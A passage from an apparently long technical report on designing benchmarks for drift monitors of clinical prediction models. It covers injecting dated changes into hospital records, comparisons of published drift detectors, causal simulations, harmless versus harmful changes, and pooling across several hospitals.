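| eICU | 208 | 2014–2015 | One year |
| SICdb | 1 | 2013–2021 | One year |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 1 | 2003–2016 | Seven-year periods in the study by Senosy and colleagues |
| HiRID | 1 | 2008–2016 | None across years |

Coarse dates can make an alarm seem to come before the change it detected. Suppose a model's sensitivity falls from 0.60 to 0.50 at the start of 2012, and the designer knows only that each patient dates from 2011–2013. If the designer spreads these patients at random over the three years, a third of each year's patients come from before the change and two thirds from after it. Measured sensitivity is then about 0.53 in all three years, so the decline seems to begin in January 2011, a year early. Zhou and colleagues instead placed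 each MIMIC patient in the middle year of the period. They suspect the coarse dates are one reason performance on the MIMIC data looked so stable.

A designer can handle this by reporting delays only in units that the dates support. Measuring a delay in weeks requires true dates. A hospital might share these under an agreement, or keep them in-house and run the benchmark's code itself.

Another solution is to give each real patient an artificial date and inject a change on a chosen day, so that its onset is known exactly. The artificial dates mix patients from different years evenly, which removes the onset of historical changes. But they also remove seasonal patterns and slow trends, which probably makes the monitor's task too easy.

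### Unlabelled changes in real records

Accurate dates do not show which changes took place. Nestor and colleagues noticed that one type of blood pressure measurement in MIMIC-III suddenly became more frequent in 2004. In Amsterdam, Senosy and colleagues found that the median breath delivered by ventilators fell from 6.9 to 6.3 millilitres per kilogram of predicted body weight between the two periods. The share of medical rather than surgical patients rose from 51% to 61%. Gradual changes like these may have no clear start.

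An apparent false alarm may be correct, because patient records can contain real changes that the benchmark's designer did not inject. Suppose a designer injects a harmful change into one hospital's records in month 13, and a monitor raises an alarm in month 8. The hospital may have started a home-care scheme in month 6 that weakened the link between the model's inputs and readmission. Counting the alarm as false would then penalise the monitor for detecting a real change.

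The designer can look for such events by asking hospital staff and reading their logs of system changes. EMDOT's diagnostic plots also help, since they show how common each input is over time and how heavily the model relies on it. The list of events should be final before anyone runs a monitor, so that the monitor's developers can't search the records afterward for an event to excuse each false alarm.

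The designer can also use stored outcomes to compare the model's performance before and after an alarm. Three months at one hospital include about 300 returning patients. The difference in sensitivity between two such periods has a standard error of √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 300), or 0.04, so a real fall of 0.05 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Pooling all ten hospitals reduces the standard error to about 0.013, but this helps only if the change affected most of the hospitals.

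It also helps to replay the same records with and without the injected change. If the alarm in month 8 occurs in both replays, the injection did not cause it, though it may be a correct response to something else.

To create a no-change run for counting false alarms, the designer can shuffle patients across months. This erases any real change, so every alarm is false. Suppose a monitor raises one alarm in 36 months of shuffled records and four in the original order. The three extra alarms could be responses to real changes or false alarms caused by ordinary correlations over time. The monitor's false-alarm rate on real data is therefore probably between one and four per 36 months, and a benchmark should report both figures.

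## Adding changes whose date and size are known

To inject a change into stored records, a benchmark designer chooses an onset d, a transformation to apply to the records, its size, and a transition width w, the time the change takes to complete. An abrupt change has a width of zero, so the designer transforms every record from d onwards. In a gradual change, old and new kinds of record arrive side by side for a while. The designer transforms a record that arrives at time t with probability

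p(t) = (t − d) / w

until the transition ends at d + w, and transforms every record after that.

Suppose that the link between inputs and readmission weakens at one hospital from the start of month 13, and that the transition takes three months. On average, the result looks like this:

| Month | Share of records transformed | Correctly flagged, of 100 returning | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 60 | 0.60 |
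| 13 | 0.17 | 58.3 | 0.58 |
| 14 | 0.50 | 55 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 0.83 | 51.7 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 1 | 50 | 0.50 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the loss becomes harmful only in the middle of month 14, six weeks after the onset. A benchmark should record both dates. If it measured the delay only from the onset, a performance monitor's delay would include six weeks in which the model was still within tolerance.

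To weaken the link without changing the inputs, the designer changes stored outcomes. Each correctly flagged patient is relabeled as not returning with probability 1/6, and each unflagged patient who did not return is relabeled as returning with probability 10/810. On average, ten patients are relabeled in each direction, which leaves 100 returning patients and 150 flags, of which only 50 are correct. Because the rule depends on one model's flags, it sets the size of the drop in performance for that model only. A rule based on inputs, such as age and earlier admissions, works for any clinical model, but the designer then has to measure each model's drop.

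The number of changed outcomes also varies by chance. Here an average of ten correct flags are lost each month, with a standard deviation of 2.9, so one month might lose 6 and the next 14. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study using data from the online retailer Trendyol, changes labels while leaving the inputs unchanged. For every record, it stores whether the record was eligible for the change, how large the expected change was, and whether the label flipped. It tests a strong and a weak version of each kind of change. The weak version is meant to find the point at which monitors fail, which is useful because a test that every monitor passes can't rank them.

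Changing only the inputs is harder. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), a study of loan data, notes that adding noise to inputs without changing the labels also alters the relationship between the two. If a designer adds ten years to every recorded age, patients recorded as 70 have the outcomes of 60-year-olds. To change only the mix of patients, the designer should select records instead of editing them, for example by sampling older patients more often.

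Some designs alter the model's predictions instead of the patient data. Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, injected random values into a model's predicted probabilities for 20%, 30% or 50% of the length of each series. This is quick, and the date of the change is known exactly. But the altered predictions have no corresponding outcomes, so the test can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

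### Fourteen detectors on seven datasets

Cerqueira and colleagues used the formula above to compare 14 drift detectors on seven public datasets. None of the data are clinical. They cover subjects such as electricity prices, forest cover and gas sensors, with between 8,563 and 100,000 records each. A trial works as follows:

1. Shuffle the records to remove any real changes.
2. Pick a random onset between 50% and 80% of the way through.
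3. Transform the records after the onset, either all at once or gradually over 500 to 2,500 records.
4. Let a classifier predict each record, update the detector, and then train the classifier on that record's true label.

The researchers ran 50 trials for each dataset and kind of change. Before testing a detector on one dataset, they tuned its settings on the other six.

They injected four kinds of change. Feature filtering drops every record in which one chosen input is above its median. Feature permutation shuffles the order of the inputs, as if age appeared in the blood pressure column. A class prior change drops some of the records with one chosen label. A label swap gives the records of one class the label of another without changing their inputs.

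The table gives average F1 scores for abrupt changes. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes the detector found.

| Detector | What it tracks | Filtering | Permutation | Class prior | Label swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Errors | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | Errors | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ABCD | Errors | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
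| ADWIN | Errors | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| CUSUM | Errors | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| STUDD | A second model's imitation of the classifier | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| ABCD(X) | Inputs | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SEED and STEPD ranked high most consistently, and most detectors did worse on gradual changes than on abrupt ones. But a high rank did not always mean good performance. A detector called GMA had the best average rank for gradual filtering, but it found every change only because it raised alarms constantly, and about 7% of those alarms were correct.

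STUDD and ABCD(X) work without labels, and both did badly on the class prior change and the label swap. Cerqueira and colleagues say this is because such detectors can't observe changes that affect only the label. That explains ABCD(X)'s poor result on the label swap, which leaves the inputs unchanged. It is less convincing for the class prior change, which also alters the mix of inputs. ABCD(X) scored only 0.02 even on filtering, which directly changes the inputs. It seems to detect only drastic changes such as scrambled columns, which a simple check of each input's range would probably find too.

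Dropping records also lowers the patient count, which a hospital benchmark should avoid because a monitor could detect the change just by counting patients. If the designer drops half of the returning patients, for example, monthly discharges fall from 1,000 to 950. Replacing the 50 dropped patients with patients who did not return keeps the total at 1,000.

Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling destroys the time structure of the data and that the true label arrives immediately after each prediction, unlike in most hospitals. Their classifier also keeps learning, which most clinical models don't. Its errors can rise after a change and then fall as it adapts, so a detector may have only a short time to detect the change. A fixed clinical model keeps making more errors until somebody intervenes. The scores also depend on the classifier. On label swaps in the electricity data,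 SEED's F1 score was 0.54 with the study's main classifier and 0.82 with another. The results are a reasonable guide to which detectors to try first, but the scores probably won't carry over to hospitals.

A benchmark can keep the time structure by not shuffling the data. For example, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* keeps 11 yearly windows of loans in order and adds changes on top of the natural drift. Its baseline is the same data without the added changes.

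### Changing one cause at a time

A designer can also generate records from a structural causal model, a set of equations that each compute one variable from its direct causes and random noise. If the designer changes one equation, the effects pass to every variable downstream.

Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *CaDrift*, built time structure into such a model by letting part of the noise carry over from one record to the next:

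N(t) = ρN(t−1) + ε(t)

Here ε(t) is new noise, and ρ sets how much of the old noise remains. Even with ρ at 0.1, a statistical test found correlation over time in every variable. The generator can produce abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurrent changes. In an incremental change, the distribution moves a little with every record. In a recurrent change, an earlier state returns, as with seasons. But the generator's variables and equations are artificial, so it can't show which changes matter in a clinic.

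Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, estimated the equations from real data instead. They used a survey of mental health in technology workplaces and a classifier that predicts whether a respondent has sought treatment. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Use an algorithm to infer from statistical dependencies which variables influence which, with constraints such as treating age as a starting point that no other variable affects.
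2. Fit a regression that predicts each variable from its direct causes.
3. Generate artificial respondents and compare them with the real ones. The check covers the relationships between variables, each variable's distribution, and the classifier's performance. The classifier's precision (another name for PPV) was 0.796 on both groups.
4. Weaken one relationship in small steps, generate new respondents at each step, and test the unchanged classifier on them.

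In the main scenario, employees whose mental health interferes with their work become less likely to seek professional help. To weaken the link between work interference and seeking help, the researchers multiplied the relevant coefficients by 1 + δ and lowered δ from 0 to −0.5 in 20 steps. Precision fell from 0.78 to 0.69. It dropped below their safety limit of 0.70 when the link was about 35% weaker, although this point ranged from 21% to 44% across 50 repeated simulations. Recall (sensitivity) fell from 0.83 to 0.73 in their step-by-step figures, although they describe it as stable.

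Monitors that don't use labels gave no reliable signal of this decline. Lafrance and colleagues tried two methods that compared the distribution of each input separately and one that examined the inputs together. One of the single-input methods crossed its alarm limit at 14 of the 21 settings tested, including some with almost no change. The researchers attribute these alarms to sampling noise across 22 inputs, which must be right because the simulation never altered the inputs.

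The causal model guarantees this result. Treatment is the last variable in the model, so weakening its equation changes nothing else, and neither the inputs nor the fixed classifier's predictions can drift. The scenario is therefore a good way to check a benchmark. A monitor that uses only inputs should raise alarms exactly as often as in a no-change run. If it raises more, the designer has probably altered the inputs by accident.

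Changing an equation early in the causal chain also affects the variables that depend on it. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives an example in which illness affects whether a doctor orders a laboratory test, and a model uses both the test result and whether the doctor ordered the test. The designer changes only the ordering rule, by adding δ₀ + δ₁Y to the log-odds of a test, where Y is 1 for sick patients and 0 for others. Suppose that doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. With δ₀ = −1 and δ₁ = 0, these shares fall to 50% and 12%. In the paper's example, slightly more testing improved the model's performance a little, much more testing made it worse, and less testing did more harm than extra testing. A monitor could detect a drop in testing without outcome data, because more test results would be missing.

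A cruder way to weaken a relationship is to shuffle one input among respondents. Lafrance and colleagues found that this lowered precision to 0.55, and they present the causal method as more realistic. But they compare shuffling all of the answers with only halving the strength of the relationship. With half of the answers shuffled, precision was 0.70, close to the causal method's result at its strongest setting. The better argument for the causal method is that shuffling also breaks the input's relationships with other inputs, which could let a monitor detect a change that it should not be able to detect.

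The causal method assumes that the data include all common causes of the variables and that the relationships between variables are mostly linear. Hospital records are unlikely to satisfy either condition. Each survey respondent is also independent of the others, so the simulation has no more time structure than shuffled data. Editing real records is therefore the better default, and a causal model is most useful for changes that editing can't produce. For example, a designer can simulate less testing by deleting stored results, but can't simulate more testing this way because the records contain no results for tests that nobody ordered.

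### A catalogue of clinical changes

A benchmark needs changes that resemble real events in hospitals. *TRIAGE*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, lists guidelines, coding systems, devices, patient demographics, laboratory assays and emerging diseases as sources of shifting data. The table gives a way to inject several of these changes and a few others.

| Change | What it alters | How to inject it |
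|---|---|---|
| New assay units | One laboratory value | Multiply results measured after the onset by the conversion factor |
| New test kit | One laboratory value, usually slightly | Apply a small factor or offset to results measured after the onset |
| Less testing | Which results are missing | Delete results with a probability that depends on the patient's condition |
| Scanner replacement | Image brightness, contrast and noise | Alter the images, or switch to images from another scanner |
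| Coding change | Diagnosis inputs, and sometimes the recorded outcome | Translate old codes into new ones and leave codes without a match empty |
| Epidemic | Patient mix, outcome frequency and often the link | Add patients from a real epidemic and remove some planned admissions |
| New treatment | Outcomes of eligible patients | Turn a set share of their bad outcomes into good ones |
| Broken data feed | One or more inputs | Delete new values, or keep repeating the last one received |

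A change of units is the easiest change to inject and probably the easiest to detect. If a laboratory switches creatinine from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, a value of 1.0 becomes 88.4.

Scanner changes can be harder to notice. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) report in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* that new scanners or image software can shift clinically relevant performance measures even when a model's AUROC holds up. The designer should therefore measure harm at the threshold the hospital uses. The effect also depends on the model. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, a study of ultrasound models for breast cancer, some models generalised well to the new software and others generalised poorly.

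A new treatment can make a model overestimate risk. For example, according to *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*, a model trained before vaccination to predict COVID-19 deaths would greatly overestimate them once most patients had received a vaccine. To simulate a new treatment, the benchmark designer takes the eligible patients who died and changes each one's outcome to survival with a fixed probability, widening the group of eligible patients as the treatment spreads.

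A broken data feed can keep repeating old results instead of leaving gaps. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) studied a model in Bern that warns of organ failure in intensive care. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since the last lactate test rose from under 2 hours to over 22. The model had apparently learned that doctors order fewer tests for patients they aren't worried about. A feed that repeated old results could therefore make very sick patients look safe, and a monitor that counted missing values would not detect the fault.

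Some changes are temporary, so they need an end date as well as an onset. Noori and colleagues studied a model that predicts missed appointments at a New York health system. They found that severe weather raised the share of missed appointments by 5.5 percentage points on average and lowered the model's AUROC by up to 0.084. A monitor that pooled a whole month of appointments could easily miss a two-day storm. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) found no overall shift from COVID-19 at seven Toronto hospitals, but when they used 14-day windows they found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

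Benchmarks should also vary the number of affected patients. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested detection on synthetic changes and on the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and found that it depended heavily on sample size.

### Harmless changes

A benchmark also needs harmless changes, and Noori and colleagues describe a real one at Clalit Health Services in Israel. Clalit uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which chronically ill patients will need hospital care within a year, and nurses follow up with those at highest risk. One input is the patient's most recent result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), a blood test. In March 2023 Clalit's laboratories switched to a new LDH testing kit. A monitor of the inputs detected a shift in mid-2023, and an investigation traced it to the kit.

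Clalit estimated the effect by running the model on past data every three months from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the predicted risk had shifted by more than 0.1% for nearly 10% of patients and by more than 1% for about 1%. Noori and colleagues warn that such small shifts can lead to clinically meaningful errors, though a change in risk from 10% to 10.1% would rarely alter a patient's care. They acknowledge that the effect would have mattered more for an input with greater weight in the model.

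The change was probably harmless, but the published figures aren't enough to be sure, because they give the shift in predicted risks and not the loss in performance. Suppose that a similar change removed the flags from 1% of patients in the readmission example, or 10 patients a month at one hospital. If these were typical flagged patients, 4 of them would return, and sensitivity would fall from 0.60 to 0.56, which is within the tolerance of 0.05. If all 10 returned, it would fall to 0.50, which is outside the tolerance. The designer should therefore calculate the harm by running the clinical model on the same records with and without the change and comparing its performance.

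The Clalit case also shows why a change in a laboratory test should be injected only into new measurements. The laboratories switched kits at a single point in time, but the LDH input drifted over 18 months because it holds each patient's most recent result and patients return for testing at different times. If patients have the test at random intervals that average a year, 22% of them will have a result from the new kit after 3 months and 78% after 18 months. Altering every patient's LDH input on the day of the switch would make the change far too easy to detect. Altering only the new measurements reproduces the gradual drift, so the designer doesn't need to set a transition width.

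It is hard to predict which changes will be harmless. Two of the Toronto hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage, and Subasri and colleagues found no resulting data shift. At another hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered BNP and D-dimer tests. Both changes shifted the data, and the AUROC of a model that predicts deaths in hospital fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. However, the Toronto monitor compared the model's outputs, so it could have missed a change in troponin values that the model hardly used.

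Simulations can also include harmless changes. In two of Barboza and colleagues' artificial datasets, a change in the inputs alone caused no visible drop in the classifiers' accuracy. Lafrance and colleagues weakened the relationships behind four other important inputs by up to half, and precision never fell below their limit for long enough to count as a failure. A benchmark could pair one of these harmless changes with the harmful scenario, so that two changes of the same nominal size, starting on the same day, require different responses from a performance monitor.

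## Simulating several hospitals at once

An injected change can start at one hospital, spread through a network in stages, or reach every hospital on the same day, so a benchmark needs a separate onset for each hospital. The hospitals should also differ before the change begins. If the designer copied one hospital ten times, a monitor that treated all ten alike would do well in the benchmark but could still fail in practice.

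### How much real hospitals differ

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested a sepsis model from Epic, a maker of medical record software, at four US health systems. Between 2.2% and 7.1% of patients had sepsis, depending on the system. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one system and 37 at another. At these cut-offs, PPV ranged from 0.13 to 0.26. A monitor that compared every hospital against the same PPV would raise alarms at hospitals where nothing had changed. The four models differed slightly because each system had tuned the model on its own past patients.

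Hospitals in the same network can also differ. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes a readmission model at three Duke University hospitals, where readmission rates ranged from 10.0% to 12.4% and AUROC from 0.72 to 0.76. The performance of the older version of Epic's sepsis model varied much more across nine hospitals, with AUROC ranging from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. The Duke figures are a sensible default for the readmission example, and the sepsis figures could be a harder setting.

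Patient volume can vary even more. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) studied a readmission model at a city hospital and two rural hospitals in Tennessee. In 2022 the model made about 41,000 predictions at the city hospital, 4,000 at one rural hospital and 1,200 at the other. If a hospital in the running example discharged 100 patients a month instead of 1,000, about ten would return, and the standard error of its monthly sensitivity would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 0.15. A fall in sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.45 would then be within ordinary monthly variation.

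Sampling a small hospital's records repeatedly makes it look bigger but adds no information. Brown and colleagues tried this when they recalibrated the readmission model. The smallest hospital had about 900 records a year for this, and statistical guidelines called for about 15,300. Repeated sampling helped at the larger rural hospital but not at the smallest one, probably because the recalibration fitted the quirks of a few patients. A safer way to study volume is to draw a small random sample from a large hospital's records, which changes the volume but keeps the patient mix the same.

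Equipment is easier to vary. The designer can give each hospital its own laboratory units, test kits and scanners, with separate replacement dates.

Hospitals also differ in how completely they record outcomes, because some patients return to a different hospital. If 20 of the 100 returning patients go elsewhere, a hospital's own records show only 80 readmissions. If the model flags the same share of those 20 patients as of the other 80, measured sensitivity is still 0.60, but only 48 of the 150 flags look correct, so PPV is 0.32 instead of 0.40. If the hospitals later linked their records, measured PPV would rise to 0.40 at once, although neither the patients nor the model had changed. Linking records is therefore a good example of a harmless change to include in a benchmark.

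A monitor has less history at hospitals that adopt a model later. Wong and colleagues collected data at each health system starting when it adopted the new sepsis model, and the adoption dates ranged from August 2023 to November 2024. In a simulation, a hospital that adopts the readmission model in month 13 has no earlier record of the model's normal performance. If a harmful change begins there in the same month, the monitor needs reference data from somewhere else.

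### Different drift at two German hospitals

Hospitals can also drift differently. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues used about 371,000 hospital cases from a community hospital and a specialist heart and diabetes centre. They trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each hospital on earlier years and tested them on later ones, up to 2021. AUROC did not change significantly for any of the six models.

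The rate of alerts to clinicians changed only at the community hospital. The table gives the share of patients for whom the sepsis model raised an alert. The last row is a simple average of the two hospitals' rates.

| Sepsis alert rate | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community hospital | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| Heart and diabetes centre | 12.8% | 12.5% | 12.8% |
| Average | 13.0% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

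The average alert rate rises by only half as much as the community hospital's rate, and it can't be used to tell which hospital to investigate. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suggest that alerts increased because patient records had grown longer, which gave the model more data. But records also grew longer at the heart centre, where the alert rate stayed flat, so this can't be the whole explanation.

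Calibration shifted for sepsis at both hospitals and for delirium at the community hospital, but not for kidney injury. The researchers suspect this is due to how hospitals record these outcomes. Kidney injury was defined by laboratory values, while sepsis and delirium were defined by discharge codes, which depend on coding habits. Recorded delirium at the heart centre had already risen in earlier years, when staff were making an effort to recognise it.

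The study recommends monitoring each hospital separately, and its results support that. But each hospital also had its own models, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from the hospitals. A benchmark can separate the hospital's effect from the model's by running the same clinical model at every hospital. An independent test is also desirable because eight of the 12 authors worked for Dedalus, a health software company.

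### One hospital, several or all of them

*DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on machine learning across networked devices, distinguishes synchronous drift, in which every device changes in the same way at the same time, from asynchronous drift, in which devices change at different times. It describes asynchronous drift as more common in practice, because devices often operate in separate environments. Asynchronous drift is probably the more common kind in hospitals too.

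A benchmark should include at least the following patterns:

| Pattern | Possible cause | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital | A laboratory changes its test kit | Month 13 at hospital 1 |
| In stages | A network replaces its record software | Month 13 at hospital 1, month 14 at hospital 2, and so on to month 22 at hospital 10 |
| All at once | A national coding change | Month 13 at every hospital |

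Staged changes complicate updates to the clinical model. In *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift*, Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) found that when sites train a single shared model without pooling their data, it adapts poorly if drift reaches the sites at different times. In month 16 of the staged example, four hospitals would need a model for the new software and six would still need the old one. The benchmark's update schedule should therefore allow hospitals to run different versions.

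A change that affects a whole network can still be hard to date. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that estimates the risk of hospitalisation or death for more than 5 million US veterans a year. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, PPV fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. More than half of this fall came before most of the COVID-19 pandemic, to which Kolla and colleagues mainly link the drift. Their yearly counts imply that PPV fell from 18.4% for the December 2018 scores to 15.7% for the December 2019 scores, whose 90-day outcomes were complete by March 2020.

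### When pooling hides a change and when it helps

Suppose sensitivity falls from 0.60 to 0.45 at one of the ten hospitals in the readmission example. With 100 returning patients a month, that hospital's estimate has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 0.049, so the fall is about three standard errors.

A monitor that pools all ten hospitals has 1,000 returning patients a month and a standard error of 0.015. But nine hospitals still have a sensitivity of 0.60, so the pooled figure falls only to 0.585, a drop of about one standard error. The CUSUM chart from the first section takes about ten months on average to detect a shift of that size. The affected hospital's own chart would usually raise an alarm in the second or third month.

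The reverse happens if a smaller change affects every hospital. Suppose sensitivity falls from 0.60 to 0.54 at all ten. The drop is 1.2 standard errors at any one hospital but 3.9 in the pooled data.

| Fall in sensitivity | Hospitals affected | Shift at an affected hospital, in standard errors | Pooled shift, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
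| 0.15 | 4 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.06 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.06 | 10 | 1.2 | 3.9 |

If a change affects m of H equally large hospitals, the shift in the pooled data, measured in standard errors, is m/√H times the shift at a single affected hospital. Pooling therefore gives a stronger signal when m is greater than √H, which for ten hospitals means four or more.

This rule does not adjust for the ten chances of a false alarm that ten local charts give each month. *Sequential detection of a temporary change in multivariate time series* (Watson, Septier and colleagues, 2021) made a fairer comparison by setting every method to the same false-alarm rate. It ran a CUSUM chart on each of ten simulated sensors and combined the charts by using either the highest of the ten values or their sum. The highest value detected changes sooner when they affected one or two sensors, and the sum was faster when they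 affected three or more.

The sum is slow to detect isolated changes because it includes noise from every unaffected stream, as *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (2012) points out. That paper instead assumes in advance that a certain fraction of the sensors will be affected and gives weak signals less weight. Another solution is to run a chart for every possible group of affected hospitals, but *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) warns that the number of groups doubles with each added stream. Ten hospitals form 1,023 possible groups, which a computer can handle easily, but 100 hospitals form more than 10³⁰.

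Halme and Koivunen also compared six methods on 100 simulated streams. They kept the total strength of the change the same but spread it over 1, 25, 50 or all 100 streams. Methods designed for isolated changes were fastest when few streams changed. A method that pulls noisy estimates towards a common value became more competitive as the change spread. No method was best in every case, so the ranking of monitors can depend on which scenarios a benchmark includes. A benchmark in which only one hospital ever failed would give local monitors an unfair advantage. Benchmarks should therefore vary the number of affected hospitals and report results separately for each number.

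The benchmark also has to state whether it judges harm at each hospital or across the network. If the tolerance is 0.05, a fall in performance of 0.15 at one hospital is harmful there, but the resulting pooled fall of 0.015 is within tolerance. A pooled monitor that raised no alarm would be correct about the network but miss the failing hospital. Since patients receive care at a particular hospital, the benchmark should define harm separately for each hospital and also report the network's average.

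Staged changes lie between the two extremes. If the drop of 0.06 spreads to one more hospital each month, starting in month 13, the pooled shift is 0.4 standard errors in month 13, 1.5 in month 16 and 3.9 in month 22. According to Halme and Koivunen, adding up the local CUSUM values works well even if the streams change at different times, because each chart keeps its own running total.

Watson and colleagues go further for temporary changes by adding up the highest value that each chart has ever reached, so a brief problem at one hospital still counts when another hospital has a problem months later. This suits their intended use, detecting a cloud of pollution as it drifts past a row of sensors. It is riskier over 36 months of hospital data because the highest values can never fall, so noise would gradually push their sum towards the limit even if nothing changed. A long run with no change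 would reveal this weakness.

### False alarms that only pooling causes

A pooled figure can fall even if no hospital gets worse. Suppose that the model has a sensitivity of 0.70 at five hospitals and 0.50 at the other five, for an average of 0.60. If the number of returning patients doubles at the weaker five, the pooled sensitivity becomes

(500 × 0.70 + 1,000 × 0.50) / 1,500 = 0.57

The fall exceeds two of the pooled monitor's original standard errors, although sensitivity is unchanged at every hospital. A local monitor would correctly raise no alarm. A benchmark should include a volume shift like this one as a harmless change.

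Pooling also works less well if hospitals share ordinary fluctuations in sensitivity, such as those caused by a bad winter for influenza. The calculation above treats the ten hospitals as independent. Suppose instead that sensitivity rises and falls everywhere together, with a standard deviation of 0.02 from month to month. Averaging over hospitals doesn't reduce this shared variation, so the pooled standard error rises from 0.0155 to √(0.0155² + 0.02²), or about 0.025. The shared fall of 0.06 then amounts to 2.4 standard errors instead of 3.9. At a single hospital, the shared variation hardly matters, because chance variation among 100 patients is much larger.

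Generating or shuffling each hospital's records independently removes this shared variation and makes pooled monitors look better than they are. Real records from the same calendar months preserve it if the designer keeps the hospitals aligned in time.

### Choosing the reference data

With several hospitals, the designer can take a monitor's reference data from four main sources:

- Local reference data come from the same hospital before the model went into use.
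- Global reference data combine all hospitals.
- Early production data come from the hospital's first weeks or months with the model.
- An adaptive reference starts with global data and gradually gives more weight to recent local data.

Data from the whole network are plentiful, but using them as the baseline can make a normal hospital look abnormal. If the model's usual sensitivity is 0.50 at one hospital and 0.60 across the network, that hospital will be about two standard errors below the baseline every month. Its CUSUM chart would raise an alarm after about four months even if the model's performance there had not changed.

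Subasri and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in their Toronto study of more than 143,000 patients over ten years. A model trained at academic hospitals did worse at community hospitals unless the researchers adapted it. An alarm on the first day at a community hospital would be a useful warning, but it would not show that the monitor can detect a change over time. A benchmark should therefore score detection of differences between hospitals separately from detection of changes over time.

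Local data avoid the mismatch, but small hospitals may have too few patients. Early production data are also scarce at first. If the reference is a single month with 100 returning patients, the comparison includes the noise of both months, and the fall from 0.60 to 0.45 is only 2.2 standard errors instead of 3.1. With a year of reference data, it is 2.9. Early data can also hide a problem, because if the model performed badly at a hospital from the first day, that performance would become the monitor's baseline.

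A monitor with an adaptive reference can miss a slow decline. Suppose sensitivity falls steadily from 0.60 to 0.45 over 36 months, about 0.004 a month. A monitor that compares each month with the average of the previous 12 always finds a gap of about 0.027, roughly half a standard error. A monitor with a fixed reference would eventually find the full fall of three standard errors. Every benchmark that includes adaptive monitors should therefore include a slow change.

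### The breast cancer simulation

Rafael-Palou and colleagues compared these choices in the simulation described earlier, which used random values. The clinical model used breast scans to predict whether chemotherapy before surgery would eliminate a tumour. Four sources of patient data stood in for four hospitals. At each one, a monitor compared batches of predicted probabilities with reference data, using a statistical test of whether two samples have the same distribution. A central monitor combined all four sources and compared them with global data.

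The team ran 27 combinations of settings 500 times each. The table gives averages, with the standard deviation of the F1 score.

| Monitor | Reference data | Changed batches detected | False alarms in unchanged batches | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Global | 55% | 7% | 0.671 ± 0.150 |
| One per source | Global | 90% | 35% | 0.723 ± 0.195 |
| One per source | Local | 86% | 14% | 0.774 ± 0.187 |
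| One per source | Early production | 66% | 20% | 0.685 ± 0.368 |
| One per source | Adaptive | 82% | 21% | 0.743 ± 0.206 |

Global reference data caused false alarms in 35% of unchanged batches at individual sources, compared with 14% for local data. Existing differences between the sources could explain this gap. Early production data gave the most erratic results.

Local monitoring had the best F1 score, but the comparison with central monitoring isn't fair because the local monitors raised false alarms about twice as often. A central monitor with a looser alarm limit would also have detected more changes. The gap of 0.10 in F1 is smaller than the standard deviation of either score. The samples were also small. There were only 235 reference patients, and two sources contributed just 11 and 14 of them. All the runs reused the same few hundred patients, so repeating the simulation thousands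 of times could not show how the monitors would perform on other patients.

The adaptive method updates its reference only if the test finds no significant change and the p-value is lower than the last one recorded. A lower p-value is stronger evidence of change, so the second condition seems backwards. Rafael-Palou and colleagues say the method still needs a full comparison with similar ones. Three of the authors, including the first, work for Quibim, a medical imaging company.

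The results are reasonable evidence that a global reference can cause false alarms at individual hospitals, but weak evidence that local monitoring is better overall. They provide little evidence about a hospital with 11 reference patients.

### When records cannot leave a hospital

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sending patient records to a central monitor. A benchmark should therefore specify whether the monitor receives full records, monthly counts, the current value of each local chart, or only alarms.

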